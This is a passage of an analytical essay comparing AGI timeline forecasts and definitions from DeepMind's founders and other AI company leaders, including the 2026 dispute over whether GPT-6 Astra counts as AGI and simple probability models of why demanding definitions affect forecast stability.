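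A 20-year plan starting in 2010 would end in 2030. When Levy concluded that AGI must be five years away, Hassabis gave it maybe a 50% chance in the next five to ten years. The plan's deadline was the earliest date in that window, and the midpoint was two and a half years later, so it is fair to question the claim that the plan is on track.

In May 2023, Hassabis told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away", according to Fortune (2023). That could be almost any year up to 2033. His forecasts became specific enough to compare only in 2025. In January he said three to five years. By March he was saying five to ten, as The Decoder reported in *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade*. The midpoint of his forecast had moved from early 2029 to late 2032.

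Hassabis may not have changed his mind in those two months. The windows meet at five years, so someone who expects AGI in about five years could give either one in conversation. If so, a casual choice of words can shift the midpoint of his forecast by more than three and a half years, and smaller shifts are weak evidence of what he believes.

By October 2026 he had come down to two to three years. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that he was "updating nearer and nearer", as Kanchwala reports. Compared with the WIRED interview, the change is

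$$\text{June 2025} + 7.5 \text{ years} \approx \text{start of 2033}, \qquad \text{October 2026} + 2.5 \text{ years} \approx \text{spring 2029}.$$

The expected wait fell by five years. Sixteen months of that was time passing, and the rest, a little over three and a half years, came from revising the forecast. If Hassabis had kept saying "five to ten years", the midpoint would have moved later, to spring 2034.

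The early end of his window moved 20 months closer, from June 2030 to October 2028, while the late end moved five years and eight months closer, from June 2035 to October 2029. Most of the change came from his no longer mentioning the early 2030s. He had already treated 2030 as possible in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was later than his whole window.

A revision of about three and a half years is no bigger than the apparent jump between January and March 2025, so the midpoints alone are weak evidence of a change of view. Hassabis's statements during 2026 strengthen the case. In April he thought there was a very good chance of AGI within five years, and in June he said three to five years, with an error of at most one year, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). From June to October the midpoint moved 14 months earlier, from mid-2030 to spring 2029. Hassabis also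 said he was updating, which he would have no reason to say if he were only rounding differently.

The forecast did not move steadily. Kanchwala says its exact trajectory is disputed and notes that other outlets cite longer windows from Davos in January and the AI summit in India in February. The October window also falls entirely within the margin of error Hassabis gave in June, which ran from two to six years.

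澎湃新闻 describes the October forecast as Hassabis's most urgent so far. It gives the shortest wait of any of these statements, but the date is almost the same as in his January 2025 forecast, with both midpoints in the first half of 2029. His forecast therefore appears to have barely moved since January 2025, but to have moved a great deal since June 2025.

His windows are also hard to compare because their probabilities are unclear. In June 2025 he attached "maybe 50%" to his window, which could mean that AGI has an even chance of arriving within ten years, or that the date by which it has an even chance is between five and ten years away. If he meant the first, his 50% date was 2035, and the midpoint calculation understates how far he has moved. He gave no probability for the October window, which could be his best guess or something he regards as nearly certain.

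### The founders no longer agree with each other

In 2025 Hassabis and Legg used "AGI" for different machines, but their forecasts largely agreed. Hassabis's threshold is close to what Legg calls full AGI, and in June Hassabis dated it to 2030–2035. In December Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later, or about 2031–2034.

By October 2026, Hassabis expected his more demanding kind of AGI in 2028 or 2029. A month earlier, Legg still gave only even odds that his own, less demanding kind would exist by 2028. Any system that meets Hassabis's definition also meets Legg's, so Hassabis should think Legg's kind is at least as likely as his own to exist by 2029.

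Legg's revision in November closed only part of this gap. If his 50% date for minimal AGI is now August 2027, and he still expects full AGI three to six years later, full AGI would arrive between 2030 and 2033, which is still later than Hassabis's window. Legg may also have shortened the interval between minimal and full AGI, in which case the two forecasts could be closer than this calculation implies.

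### What Legg meant by "human-level" in 2011

Legg's forecast looks steady if "human-level" in 2011 meant what he now calls minimal AGI. If it meant full AGI, his 50% date has moved from 2028 to somewhere between 2031 and 2034, based on his December 2025 figures, and the forecast only looks stable because the label changed.

The LessWrong interviewer introduced the phrase "human-level machine intelligence". When another question used it, he called "human level" a "rather vague term". He said a machine would no doubt be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, and that which things those were would make a big difference.

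Another of Legg's answers suggests that he had the lower threshold in mind. Asked how quickly a human-level AGI could make itself massively superhuman, he replied that the humans who understood how it worked would more likely be the ones to scale it up at first. He expected it to start improving itself only after they had made it significantly superhuman. A machine with typical human abilities would have needed their help, since most people can't do AI research, but one with the full range of human cognition, including the ability to invent new science, could presumably have done much of that research itself.

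Still, the old threshold differs from minimal AGI. Minimal AGI can't be subhuman at anything people typically do, whereas in 2011 Legg took it for granted that a human-level machine would be worse than people at some things. By that looser standard, someone could argue that the models of late 2026, which prove famous theorems but learn poorly from experience, are already human-level and that the 2011 forecast came true early. Legg could answer, as he did in 2011, that it depends on which things they are bad at.

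The older target may also have included physical skills. Legg's proto-AGI needed basic movement control, and the brain-inspired design he described in 2009 combined perception with precise motor control. Minimal AGI covers only cognitive tasks. If he expected a human-level machine in 2028 to move as well as a person, he has since dropped one of the harder requirements.

Minimal AGI is therefore the closest match for what Legg was forecasting in 2011, but it is stricter about gaps in ability and probably more lenient about whether the system needs a body. His date has changed less than his definition. Even journalists who quote him accurately can pair his date with a different definition. TIME's profile, for example, describes AGI as able to do practically any cognitive task a human can do, which covers more than the typical tasks Legg has in mind. In September 2026, 凤凰网 gave DeepMind's definition,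 a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, just before reporting Legg's 50% estimate for minimal AGI.

### Hassabis's claim that the definition stayed the same

Hassabis told WIRED in June 2025 that DeepMind had been "pretty consistent from the very beginning" about what AGI means. He mentioned Legg's part in defining the term around 2001, and said "we've always thought" of AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have.

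Hassabis's wording has hardly changed since early 2025. In March of that year he spoke of "all the complicated capabilities that humans can" exhibit, and in June he spoke of cognitive capabilities. At Davos in January 2026 he stressed the word "all", and 澎湃新闻 gives the same definition in its account of his October forecast. The two most demanding parts of the definition, invention and consistency, were also in place by June 2025. He told Levy then that current systems couldn't truly invent or come up with new scientific theories. He also called them too inconsistent, because they could reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make mistakes in high school mathematics or in counting the letters in a word.

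The examples have become more demanding, however. The 2025 wording, "new scientific theories", could include a modest theory about one family of enzymes. By 2026 Hassabis was talking about general relativity, Picasso and Mozart. He may only have been describing more vividly what he had always meant, but an AI system that produced the enzyme theory could arguably meet the 2025 wording but would fail the Einstein test.

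Between June 2025 and October 2026, his threshold for AGI stayed the same or rose, while the midpoint of his forecast moved more than three and a half years closer. He can't have reached the earlier date by lowering that threshold, at least not in his stated definition.

There is much less support for "from the very beginning". DeepMind's 2010 slogan set the goal of solving intelligence but didn't specify what would count as achieving it. The best evidence from around that time comes from Legg, and it doesn't fit the claim. The measure of intelligence he developed with Hutter made no reference to human abilities. In 2009 he was predicting something "roughly" human-level, and in 2011 he found the phrase vague. None of this required all human cognitive capabilities, and minimal AGI still requires less than that. Google was no stricter in April 2025, when it described AGI as matching humans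 at most cognitive tasks.

So if "we" includes Legg, Hassabis is wrong about the history. If he was speaking for himself, he may be right, but his recollections in 2025 and 2026 can't establish what he would have said in 2010.

His latest date is also hard to reconcile with his remark to Manyika that human experts would keep supplying the conjectures for another decade or so. If AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029, either the experts will lose that role much sooner than he said, or he will have counted as AGI a machine that can't yet supply the conjectures itself.

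## Can the founders' dates be compared with other laboratories' claims?

The heads of other AI companies also give dates for AGI, or for something close to it under another name. Each uses a different threshold, and none quite matches Legg's or Hassabis's.

### What the other companies are forecasting

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Willison 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). This is stricter than Legg's definition in one respect, since a system that only equals a bookkeeper doesn't outperform one. It is looser in another, because a system could fail completely at many jobs and still outperform humans at most work. The charter also doesn't limit the work to cognitive tasks, so plumbing and childcare count.

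Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Bloomberg in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during the US presidential term running from that month to January 2029. In the spring of 2026 Greg Brockman, the company's president, said it was "extremely clear" that AGI would come within the next couple of years, according to StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He expected its abilities to be uneven, but thought it would manage almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. This threshold differs from the one in OpenAI's charter because it leaves out physical work and sets a minimum level of ability across tasks.

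Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics and engineering. It could use a computer in every way a remote worker can and work alone on a task for days or weeks. He thought it might come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In February 2025 he said it would possibly come in 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030.

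At Davos in January 2026, the journalist Zanny Minton Beddoes asked Amodei whether he stood by this forecast. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said he didn't think it would turn out to be "that far off". He expected models that were good at coding and AI research to speed up the development of their successors. He thought this might take a few years, because AI can't easily shorten the time needed to make chips and train models, but he found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

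Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, usually predicts AI that is smarter than any human, without specifying which abilities count. In July 2020 he told *The New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In March 2024 he wrote on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. At Davos in January 2026 he said this might happen by the end of 2026, and by the end of 2027 at the latest.

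Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI tests for economic capability. His best-known test, which Hannah Fry put to Legg, is whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million. In January 2024 he told CNBC that AI able to develop and sell a product at a profit would be cheap and widely available before 2030. In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that within 12 to 18 months AI would be able to do most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and other professionals who work at a computer.

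| Speaker | Date of statement | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | January 2025 | AGI | Probably by January 2029 |
| Brockman | Spring 2026 | Almost any intellectual task on a computer | By about spring 2028 |
| Brockman | September 2026 | Not stated | Already here |
| Amodei | October 2024 | Powerful AI | As early as 2026 |
| Amodei | February 2025 | Powerful AI | Possibly 2026 or 2027 |
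| Amodei | January 2026 | Nobel level in many fields | Not far from 2026 or 2027 |
| Musk | July 2020 | Vastly smarter than humans | By mid-2025 |
| Musk | March 2024 | Smarter than any single human | 2025 |
| Musk | January 2026 | Smarter than any single human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| Suleyman | January 2024 | Running a profitable business | Before 2030 |
| Suleyman | February 2026 | Most professional tasks on a computer | February to August 2027 |

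### Whether these dates moved more than DeepMind's

Musk's predicted date has moved back about as fast as time has passed. In March 2024 his deadline was 21 months away. In January 2026, nearly two years later, it was between 11 and 23 months away.

Amodei's dates were steadier than Hassabis's. Between February 2025 and January 2026, Amodei kept to roughly 2026 or 2027, and the "few years" he allowed for delay fit the outer limit of 2030 he had already given. Over roughly the same period, the midpoint of Hassabis's forecast moved from early 2029 to late 2032, and by October 2026 it was back in 2029.

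Legg has a much longer record than Amodei. Since 1999 he has expected AGI in the 2020s, whereas Amodei's forecast for powerful AI dates from 2024. Amodei was looking only two or three years ahead and has held to that forecast for fifteen months, so he has had little time to be wrong. In August 2023 he had given an earlier date for an easier threshold, telling Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years a model might pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Someone who treated both statements as forecasts of AGI would conclude that his date had slipped by a year, but in 2024 he was describing a much more capable machine.

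The same problem makes it impossible to judge how steady OpenAI's and Suleyman's forecasts have been. Suleyman's two forecasts are for different achievements. Brockman's spring forecast of AGI within the next couple of years is technically consistent with its arriving in September, but he described a threshold in the spring and did not repeat it when he said AGI was here.

### The September 2026 dispute

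When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He added that people could reasonably call Astra the first AGI model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). He had once expected AGI to come all at once, but he now thought it had come piece by piece. In another interview, quoted by the AGI Society, he said more directly, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

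Journalists disagreed about whether this was the company's position. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that OpenAI considered Astra the likely start of AGI, and linked the claim to the charter's definition. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reported that OpenAI wasn't officially calling Astra AGI and that the view was Brockman's own. Brockman's words support Horne's account. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted by Siegler).

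Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further on September 6. He wrote on X that AGI had arrived, and pointed out that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). He had made the same declaration once earlier that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

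Within hours Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts the exchange. On September 10 the AGI Society similarly concluded that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

Legg answered both men in the *Financial Times* in the middle of the month, saying it was too early to declare AGI. 凤凰网 gives the fullest account of his reasons. He said that companies define AGI differently, but that it wasn't clear that Astra met even OpenAI's definition. The models could do some impressive things, but in his view they still fell short of AGI.

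### Which part is about words

To test whether a dispute is merely verbal, the philosopher David Chalmers has suggested forbidding the disputed word and seeing what the two sides still disagree about.

Much of this dispute is about the word "AGI", and Legg and Brockman might disagree only about whether a system like Astra should be called that. Legg can accept that Astra operates ordinary software, often faster than a person, and Brockman can accept that it fails at some things most people can do, since he had predicted in the spring that AGI would be jagged.

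Legg's remark about OpenAI's definition passes the test because he can restate it without the word "AGI", by saying that Astra does not outperform people at most economically valuable work. That is a claim about what Astra can do, and it doesn't follow from Legg's own definition. A system that failed at a single typical task would not be a minimal AGI, but it might still outperform people at most such work, so Legg needed separate evidence for this claim.

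OpenAI's GDPval is designed for this question. It measures how well models do economically valuable work, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that the company left it out of the Astra launch materials. The results OpenAI published are mixed. The AGI Society lists 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores can't be converted into a share of the economy, and people might not score 100% either, but they make it hard to argue that Astra could already do almost any intellectual task on a computer, which was Brockman's threshold in the spring. Epoch AI's trials, in which no model met the standard for an employee on any task, also support Legg's position. But nobody has tested Astra on anything like a representative sample of paid work.

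Such a test would depend on the exact wording of the definition, and people who reported on the dispute worded it differently. The charter requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Forlini writes that OpenAI once required a system to do *all* such work at least as well as people. 凤凰网's account of Legg's interview refers to most economically valuable *cognitive* work.

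These differences are large enough to decide the question. Suppose that cognitive work makes up 45% of all paid work, and that a system outperforms people at nine-tenths of it and at nothing else. Its share of all paid work is then

$$0.9 \times 45\% = 40.5\%,$$

which is less than half, so it fails the charter's test. If only cognitive work counts, its share is 90% and it passes easily. If it has to do all economically valuable work, it fails again. Legg and Brockman could agree on every number here and still reach opposite conclusions because they remembered the definition differently.

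Brockman and Legg may also have had different systems in mind. Fried reports that Brockman believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. OpenAI also had a stronger model that it had not released. Within days of these statements, the company disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that, according to OpenAI, the unreleased model produced the proposed proof and Astra then formalized and checked it. Outside experts had not yet examined it when the society wrote. If Brockman was thinking of everything OpenAI had built, Legg's reply about Astra doesn't fully answer him.

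The critics were not consistent about definitions either. Forrester, a consulting firm, argued that AGI had arrived but was barely competent, and accused independent experts of moving the threshold toward superintelligence. It noted that Marcus had helped develop a published definition of AGI but then judged Astra by ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage had agreed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester's objection to the switch is reasonable, though critics can ask for a definition without having a perfect one themselves.

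### The case against comparing dates, and its limit

Someone could argue that the founders' dates can't be compared with other people's because they are dates for different events. Each speaker's date is for the first system that meets that speaker's threshold, and Legg and Hassabis have different thresholds from OpenAI, Amodei, Musk and Suleyman. People with different thresholds can give different dates even if they agree completely about the future of AI, as Ada and Ben did, so a gap between two dates need not reflect any disagreement. Nobody knows how long it will take to get from one threshold to another, so nobody can correct for the difference. On this argument, we can't tell from a founder's date and another company's date which speaker is more optimistic.

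This argument is right except for its conclusion, because we sometimes know which of two thresholds AI has to reach first, even though we may not know how many years separate them. The entailment rule says that if every system that meets threshold $A$ also meets threshold $B$, as with Ada and Ben's thresholds, then $A$ can't arrive before $B$, and a forecaster can't consistently think $A$ more likely than $B$ by any date.

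The rule applies only within one person's beliefs, so Hassabis's forecast for a hard threshold limits what he can believe about an easier one, but not what Musk can believe. When the person with the harder threshold gives the later date, the two may agree about everything. But if that person gives the earlier date at the same probability, their different definitions can't explain the conflict, and at least one of them is wrong about the odds.

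#### A pair that can be ordered

At Davos in early 2026, Minton Beddoes reminded Hassabis that he had given a 50% chance of a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have by the end of the decade. Hassabis said he was still on the same kind of timeline. A few months later, Brockman said he was nearly certain that AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task on a computer by about spring 2028.

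A system that met Hassabis's threshold would also meet Brockman's, as long as someone connected it to a computer. Hassabis therefore had to give Brockman's event at least a 50% chance by the end of 2030. He could have given it much more. For example, he could consistently have believed all of the following:

| Event | By spring 2028 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do almost any intellectual task on a computer | 90% | 98% |
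| AI has all human cognitive capabilities | 15% | 50% |

If Hassabis held these beliefs, he would have agreed with Brockman almost exactly, so the gap of more than two years between their dates is not evidence that Hassabis was the more cautious forecaster. An interviewer could find out whether he was only by asking him when he expects AI to reach Brockman's threshold.

Legg has given separate dates for minimal and full AGI, as The Decoder reported, which makes his forecasts easier to compare with other laboratories' claims. A reader can match another company's claim with whichever of Legg's two definitions is closer to what that company means, instead of guessing how he would date an easier or harder target.

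#### A pair that can't be ordered

Amodei's forecast of powerful AI in 2026 or 2027 looks bolder than Legg's 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. If every powerful AI had to be a minimal AGI, Amodei would be predicting a harder achievement sooner, and they would probably disagree about the facts.

Amodei's essay defines powerful AI by Nobel-level ability in most relevant fields, whereas Legg's minimal AGI needs ordinary ability at every task that people can typically do. A system that makes important discoveries in biology but can't judge from a photograph which of two cars is bigger could be a powerful AI, but it would not be a minimal AGI. A system with the abilities of a typical office worker could be a minimal AGI without approaching Nobel-level ability. Either kind might come first, so the two dates don't show whether Amodei is more optimistic than Legg.

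Amodei's forecast could be compared with Legg's if we used Minton Beddoes's one-sentence summary of it instead of his essay. Moderating at Davos, she said he had forecast a model able to do "everything a human could do", and to do it as well as Nobel Prize winners in many fields. Such a model would have to do the typical tasks too, so it would be a minimal AGI and the dates could be ordered. Amodei answered her without correcting the description.

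#### Comparing reasons instead of dates

At Davos, Amodei and Hassabis disagreed about how quickly AI would progress, not just about definitions. Amodei thought that models might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months, and that AI research would then accelerate. Hassabis agreed that coding and mathematics were easier to automate, partly because a computer can check the results. He expected natural science to take longer, since testing a prediction may require an experiment. He also thought AI might lack one or two ingredients needed to invent theories, and he wasn't sure it could improve itself without a person involved.

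None of these claims depends on a definition of AGI. An observer can check whether AI does a software engineer's whole job, or whether people still have to help develop the next model. Forecasts of specific events like these are the best evidence of how far the two companies' leaders differ.

### How much the wording changes the answer

The research group AI Impacts has measured how strongly wording affects forecasts. In its surveys, it asked some AI researchers when to expect "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when to expect the full automation of labor, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. It told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

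| Year of survey | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates are of historical interest now, but the gap between the columns is still instructive. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines could do every task better than people, they could also do every occupation. By the entailment rule, the full automation of labor can't come later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the researchers put it at least 69 years later.

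AI Impacts assigned the two questions to different people at random, so individual researchers didn't necessarily contradict themselves. The two groups should therefore have had similar views, and the difference between their answers must come mostly from the questions. People asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them think of obstacles that the words "every task" don't bring to mind.

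The wording of the question affected researchers' dates more than a year of AI news did. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT became famous, the 50% date for every task moved 13 years closer, but the gap between the two questions in 2023 was about five times as large. The form of the question also mattered, though less. Researchers tended to give later dates when they were shown a year and asked for a probability than when they were shown a probability and asked for a year.

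The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, so a small sample does not explain these effects. The respondents answered a questionnaire quickly, whereas the founders have thought about AGI for decades. Still, two descriptions of almost the same event produced answers 69 years apart, so it would be rash to read much into a two-year difference between Hassabis and Amodei, who describe different events.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving took a more relaxed view of definitions in June 2026. He compared progress toward AGI to a drive to the San Francisco Bay Area. A driver leaving New York can head west without knowing whether a particular town counts as part of it, because the region's exact borders matter only when the driver gets close.

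Vague definitions caused less trouble in 2009 than in 2026 because the forecast dates were further away. If two thresholds are three years apart, confusing them can add a tenth to a 30-year wait, but it can more than double a two-year wait. The dates that Hassabis, Legg, Amodei and Suleyman gave in 2026 were mostly within five years, so the differences between their definitions had begun to matter.

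The surveys are a partial objection to Irving. Researchers who thought they were decades from the goal still gave very different answers when its description changed. His comparison is about how much definitions should matter to someone who reasons consistently, and the surveys suggest that many people don't. In his comparison, the roads also all lead to the Bay Area, but a developer could reach Amodei's threshold without first reaching Legg's.

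### What each company gains from its definition

For several years, the definition of AGI had direct financial consequences for OpenAI. Its partnership with Microsoft, which began in 2019, gave Microsoft commercial rights only to technology that fell short of AGI. The two companies then needed a way to decide when AGI had arrived, and the charter's definition was too vague for a contract. Willison recounts a report in The Information that a 2023 agreement set the threshold at systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. A narrow system could meet that threshold if it were profitable enough.

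In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one (OpenAI, 2025). At the reported rate of 20%, OpenAI would then have kept an extra $2 billion of every $10 billion in revenue. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to prefer a low threshold for AGI, and Microsoft had one to prefer a high threshold.

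Those terms no longer apply. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison concludes that the old clause is no longer in force. Quartz (2026) reports that Microsoft no longer needs to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI to work out what it owes or is owed. Tech Trenches quotes Brockman as confirming in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

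Tech Trenches points out that Brockman welcomed the AGI era 129 days after this change, and takes it as a sign that money determines how OpenAI uses the word. The timing doesn't support a simple version of that charge, because a successful declaration would have saved OpenAI money before April but not in September. But a declaration before April would also have gone to a panel of experts, who might have rejected it, whereas by September nobody had the job of checking Brockman's claim.

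OpenAI still had something to gain from publicity. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes that Astra came out before a planned stock market listing, while cheaper Chinese models were raising doubts about OpenAI's valuation. Huang's interest is even clearer. In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Revell (2026) reports that Huang credited Nvidia's chips in his announcement and mentioned that 400,000 more were on the way.

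Musk has used a low threshold for AGI and a high one within weeks of each other. When he sued OpenAI in February 2024, he argued that GPT-4 was already AGI, which would have put it outside Microsoft's license. In March he predicted that AI would be smarter than any human the following year. The lower threshold helped his lawsuit, while a dramatic forecast is more useful for raising money for an AI company.

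Suleyman's tests suit Microsoft, which sells software to the professionals whose tasks he expects AI to do. Amodei's near-term dates help Anthropic attract investors but also support his calls for policies that would constrain the company. Constantin reports that in September 2026 Amodei said the industry had to slow down, which an interest in attracting investors doesn't easily explain.

Google benefits from a high threshold for AGI because no competitor has met it. Legg's interview also coincided with the launch of the DeepMind Institute, and one of the institute's first three essays criticized Astra directly. According to 凤凰网, the DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan wrote that the transparency of the model's reasoning had declined worryingly. The institute says its essays don't represent Google's official view, but its three directors all work for Google or its parent company.

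This is a reason to check Legg's claim about Astra against independent tests, and Epoch AI's results mostly support the claim. But it doesn't explain his forecast well. He gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and he made that forecast in 2011, three years before Google bought DeepMind and four years before OpenAI existed.

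## Does a demanding definition explain steady dates?

The founders' demanding definitions of AGI may explain their steady dates better than commercial interest does. The argument runs as follows:

1. The founders set a high bar for AGI.
2. They have not changed it.
3. If a forecaster has a high bar that never changes, news about AI rarely affects the date.
4. The founders' dates therefore held steady.

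The conclusion fits Legg until November 2026. It fits Hassabis much less well, because the midpoint of his forecast twice moved by more than three years between January 2025 and October 2026.

Hassabis certainly has a high bar, but Legg's 2028 forecast is for minimal AGI, his lower threshold.

Both men have changed their definitions somewhat. In 2011 Legg expected a human-level machine to be worse than people at some things, but he now rules that out. Hassabis has used nearly the same words since early 2025, but in January 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, that he would add physical intelligence, and mentioned the elite athletes at Davos. He put a system that could do all of this five to ten years away. By October he was again describing AGI in terms of cognitive capabilities alone, according to 澎湃新闻, and expected it in two to three years. Dropping physical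 intelligence may explain part of the shorter forecast, but not all of it, because his June 2025 forecast was also five to ten years and also covered only cognition.

### Why progress in the strongest abilities hardly matters

Hassabis gave a good example of the third premise. By January 2026, AI systems were solving problems that Erdős had left open, but Hassabis told Kantrowitz that today's systems were nowhere near true invention and that it "doesn't matter how many Erdős problems you solve".

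He has a good reason to say this. If AGI needs every ability at once, it arrives only when the last ability does:

$$T_{\text{AGI}} = \max(T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n),$$

where $T_i$ is the date at which ability $i$ reaches the required level. Progress in an ability that was going to arrive early anyway doesn't bring the last one closer.

Suppose AGI needs only mathematics, long-term planning and learning on the job, and a forecaster puts their chances of arriving by some year at 0.95, 0.7 and 0.5. If the three are independent, the chance of having all of them by then is the product of those numbers.

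| | Mathematics | Planning | Learning on the job | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| After good news about mathematics | 0.99 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| After good news about learning | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.53 |

Even if mathematics became certain, the overall chance would be only 0.35. Suppose the overall chance rises by about five percentage points a year. The news about mathematics then brings the date forward by about three months, and the news about learning brings it forward by four years.

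Most AI news in 2026 was about mathematics and programming, where the models were already strong. Someone with this kind of definition could reasonably read about one famous proof after another and keep the same date for AGI.

The same multiplication makes a date based on a demanding definition less sensitive to progress in one ability, but more sensitive to progress in many. If each of ten abilities has a chance of 0.9, the chance of having all ten is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. Raising one of them to 0.99 gives 0.38, but raising all ten to 0.95 gives 0.60. New versions of general models usually improve at many things together.

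### When abilities improve together

The table also assumes the abilities are independent, so knowing whether one arrives would not change the chances of the others. Without that assumption, the same three chances could give an overall chance anywhere from 0.15 to 0.5. It is 0.15 if at most one ability is ever missing, because the three separate chances of being missing then add up to the chance that any is missing, 0.85. It is 0.5 if learning on the job never arrives without the other two.

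Dependence also changes what a forecaster can learn from a proof. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be generally fast or generally slow.

| | Mathematics | Planning | Learning on the job | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is fast | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| If progress is slow | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

The average chance for each ability is the same as before. Suppose an AI system now proves a theorem surprisingly early, and such a proof is four times as likely if progress is fast. The forecaster should then put 80% on fast progress, and the overall chance rises from 0.40 to 0.59. The forecast moves a long way because the proof is evidence about planning and learning as well as mathematics.

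The third premise therefore depends on how much the abilities have in common. In April 2026 Hassabis called computing power the biggest bottleneck, as 澎湃新闻 reports. A shortage of computing power would hold back nearly every ability, so easing it would help them all. But three months earlier he had told Kantrowitz that AGI probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. Legg similarly told Patel in 2023 that he expected episodic memory to need a change in the models' design, not just larger models. If they are right, a proof of a theorem is weaker evidence about the missing abilities than the example suggests, though probably still some evidence.

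### Later dates and steadier dates

A more demanding definition makes the forecast date later. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares two forecasts from 2026. LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as a person. Its median date was 2050. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project forecast a much narrower AI, one that could take over the coding at an AI company, for 2028. The forecasters also differ, so the definitions may not explain the whole 22-year gap.

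A demanding definition may not make a date steadier. Suppose each required ability arrives independently of the others, takes ten years on average, and has the same chance of arriving each year until it does.

| Abilities required | Average wait for the last one | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 18.3 years | 11.7 years |
| 10 | 29.3 years | 12.4 years |

Requiring ten abilities instead of one nearly triples the wait and makes the forecaster slightly more uncertain about the year. That uncertainty must eventually lead to revisions. A forecaster who always gives the average of their current beliefs, and updates those beliefs correctly, will reach the true date by the day AGI arrives. The typical distance between their first forecast and that date is the standard deviation of their initial beliefs, so a forecaster with ten requirements has more revising to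 do than one with a single requirement.

The best reply is that a demanding definition delays revisions to the forecast. While the slowest abilities show no progress, forecasters learn little about when the last one will arrive. On this account, the date should stay steady for years and then move sharply once those abilities start to improve, which is roughly how many people saw Hassabis's forecasts in 2026.

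In the example above, though, a year without progress leaves the expected wait unchanged, so the forecast date moves a year later. A demanding definition can therefore explain why somebody keeps saying "five to ten years", but it can't explain in the same way why somebody keeps saying 2028.

### Legg has the lower threshold and the steadier date

Legg's date has been steadier than Hassabis's, even though Hassabis has the more demanding definition. Hassabis asks for new physics and great art, while Legg's 2028 forecast concerns things that ordinary people do. The comparison therefore doesn't support the argument that a demanding definition keeps dates steady, though two people are a tiny sample and they express their forecasts differently.

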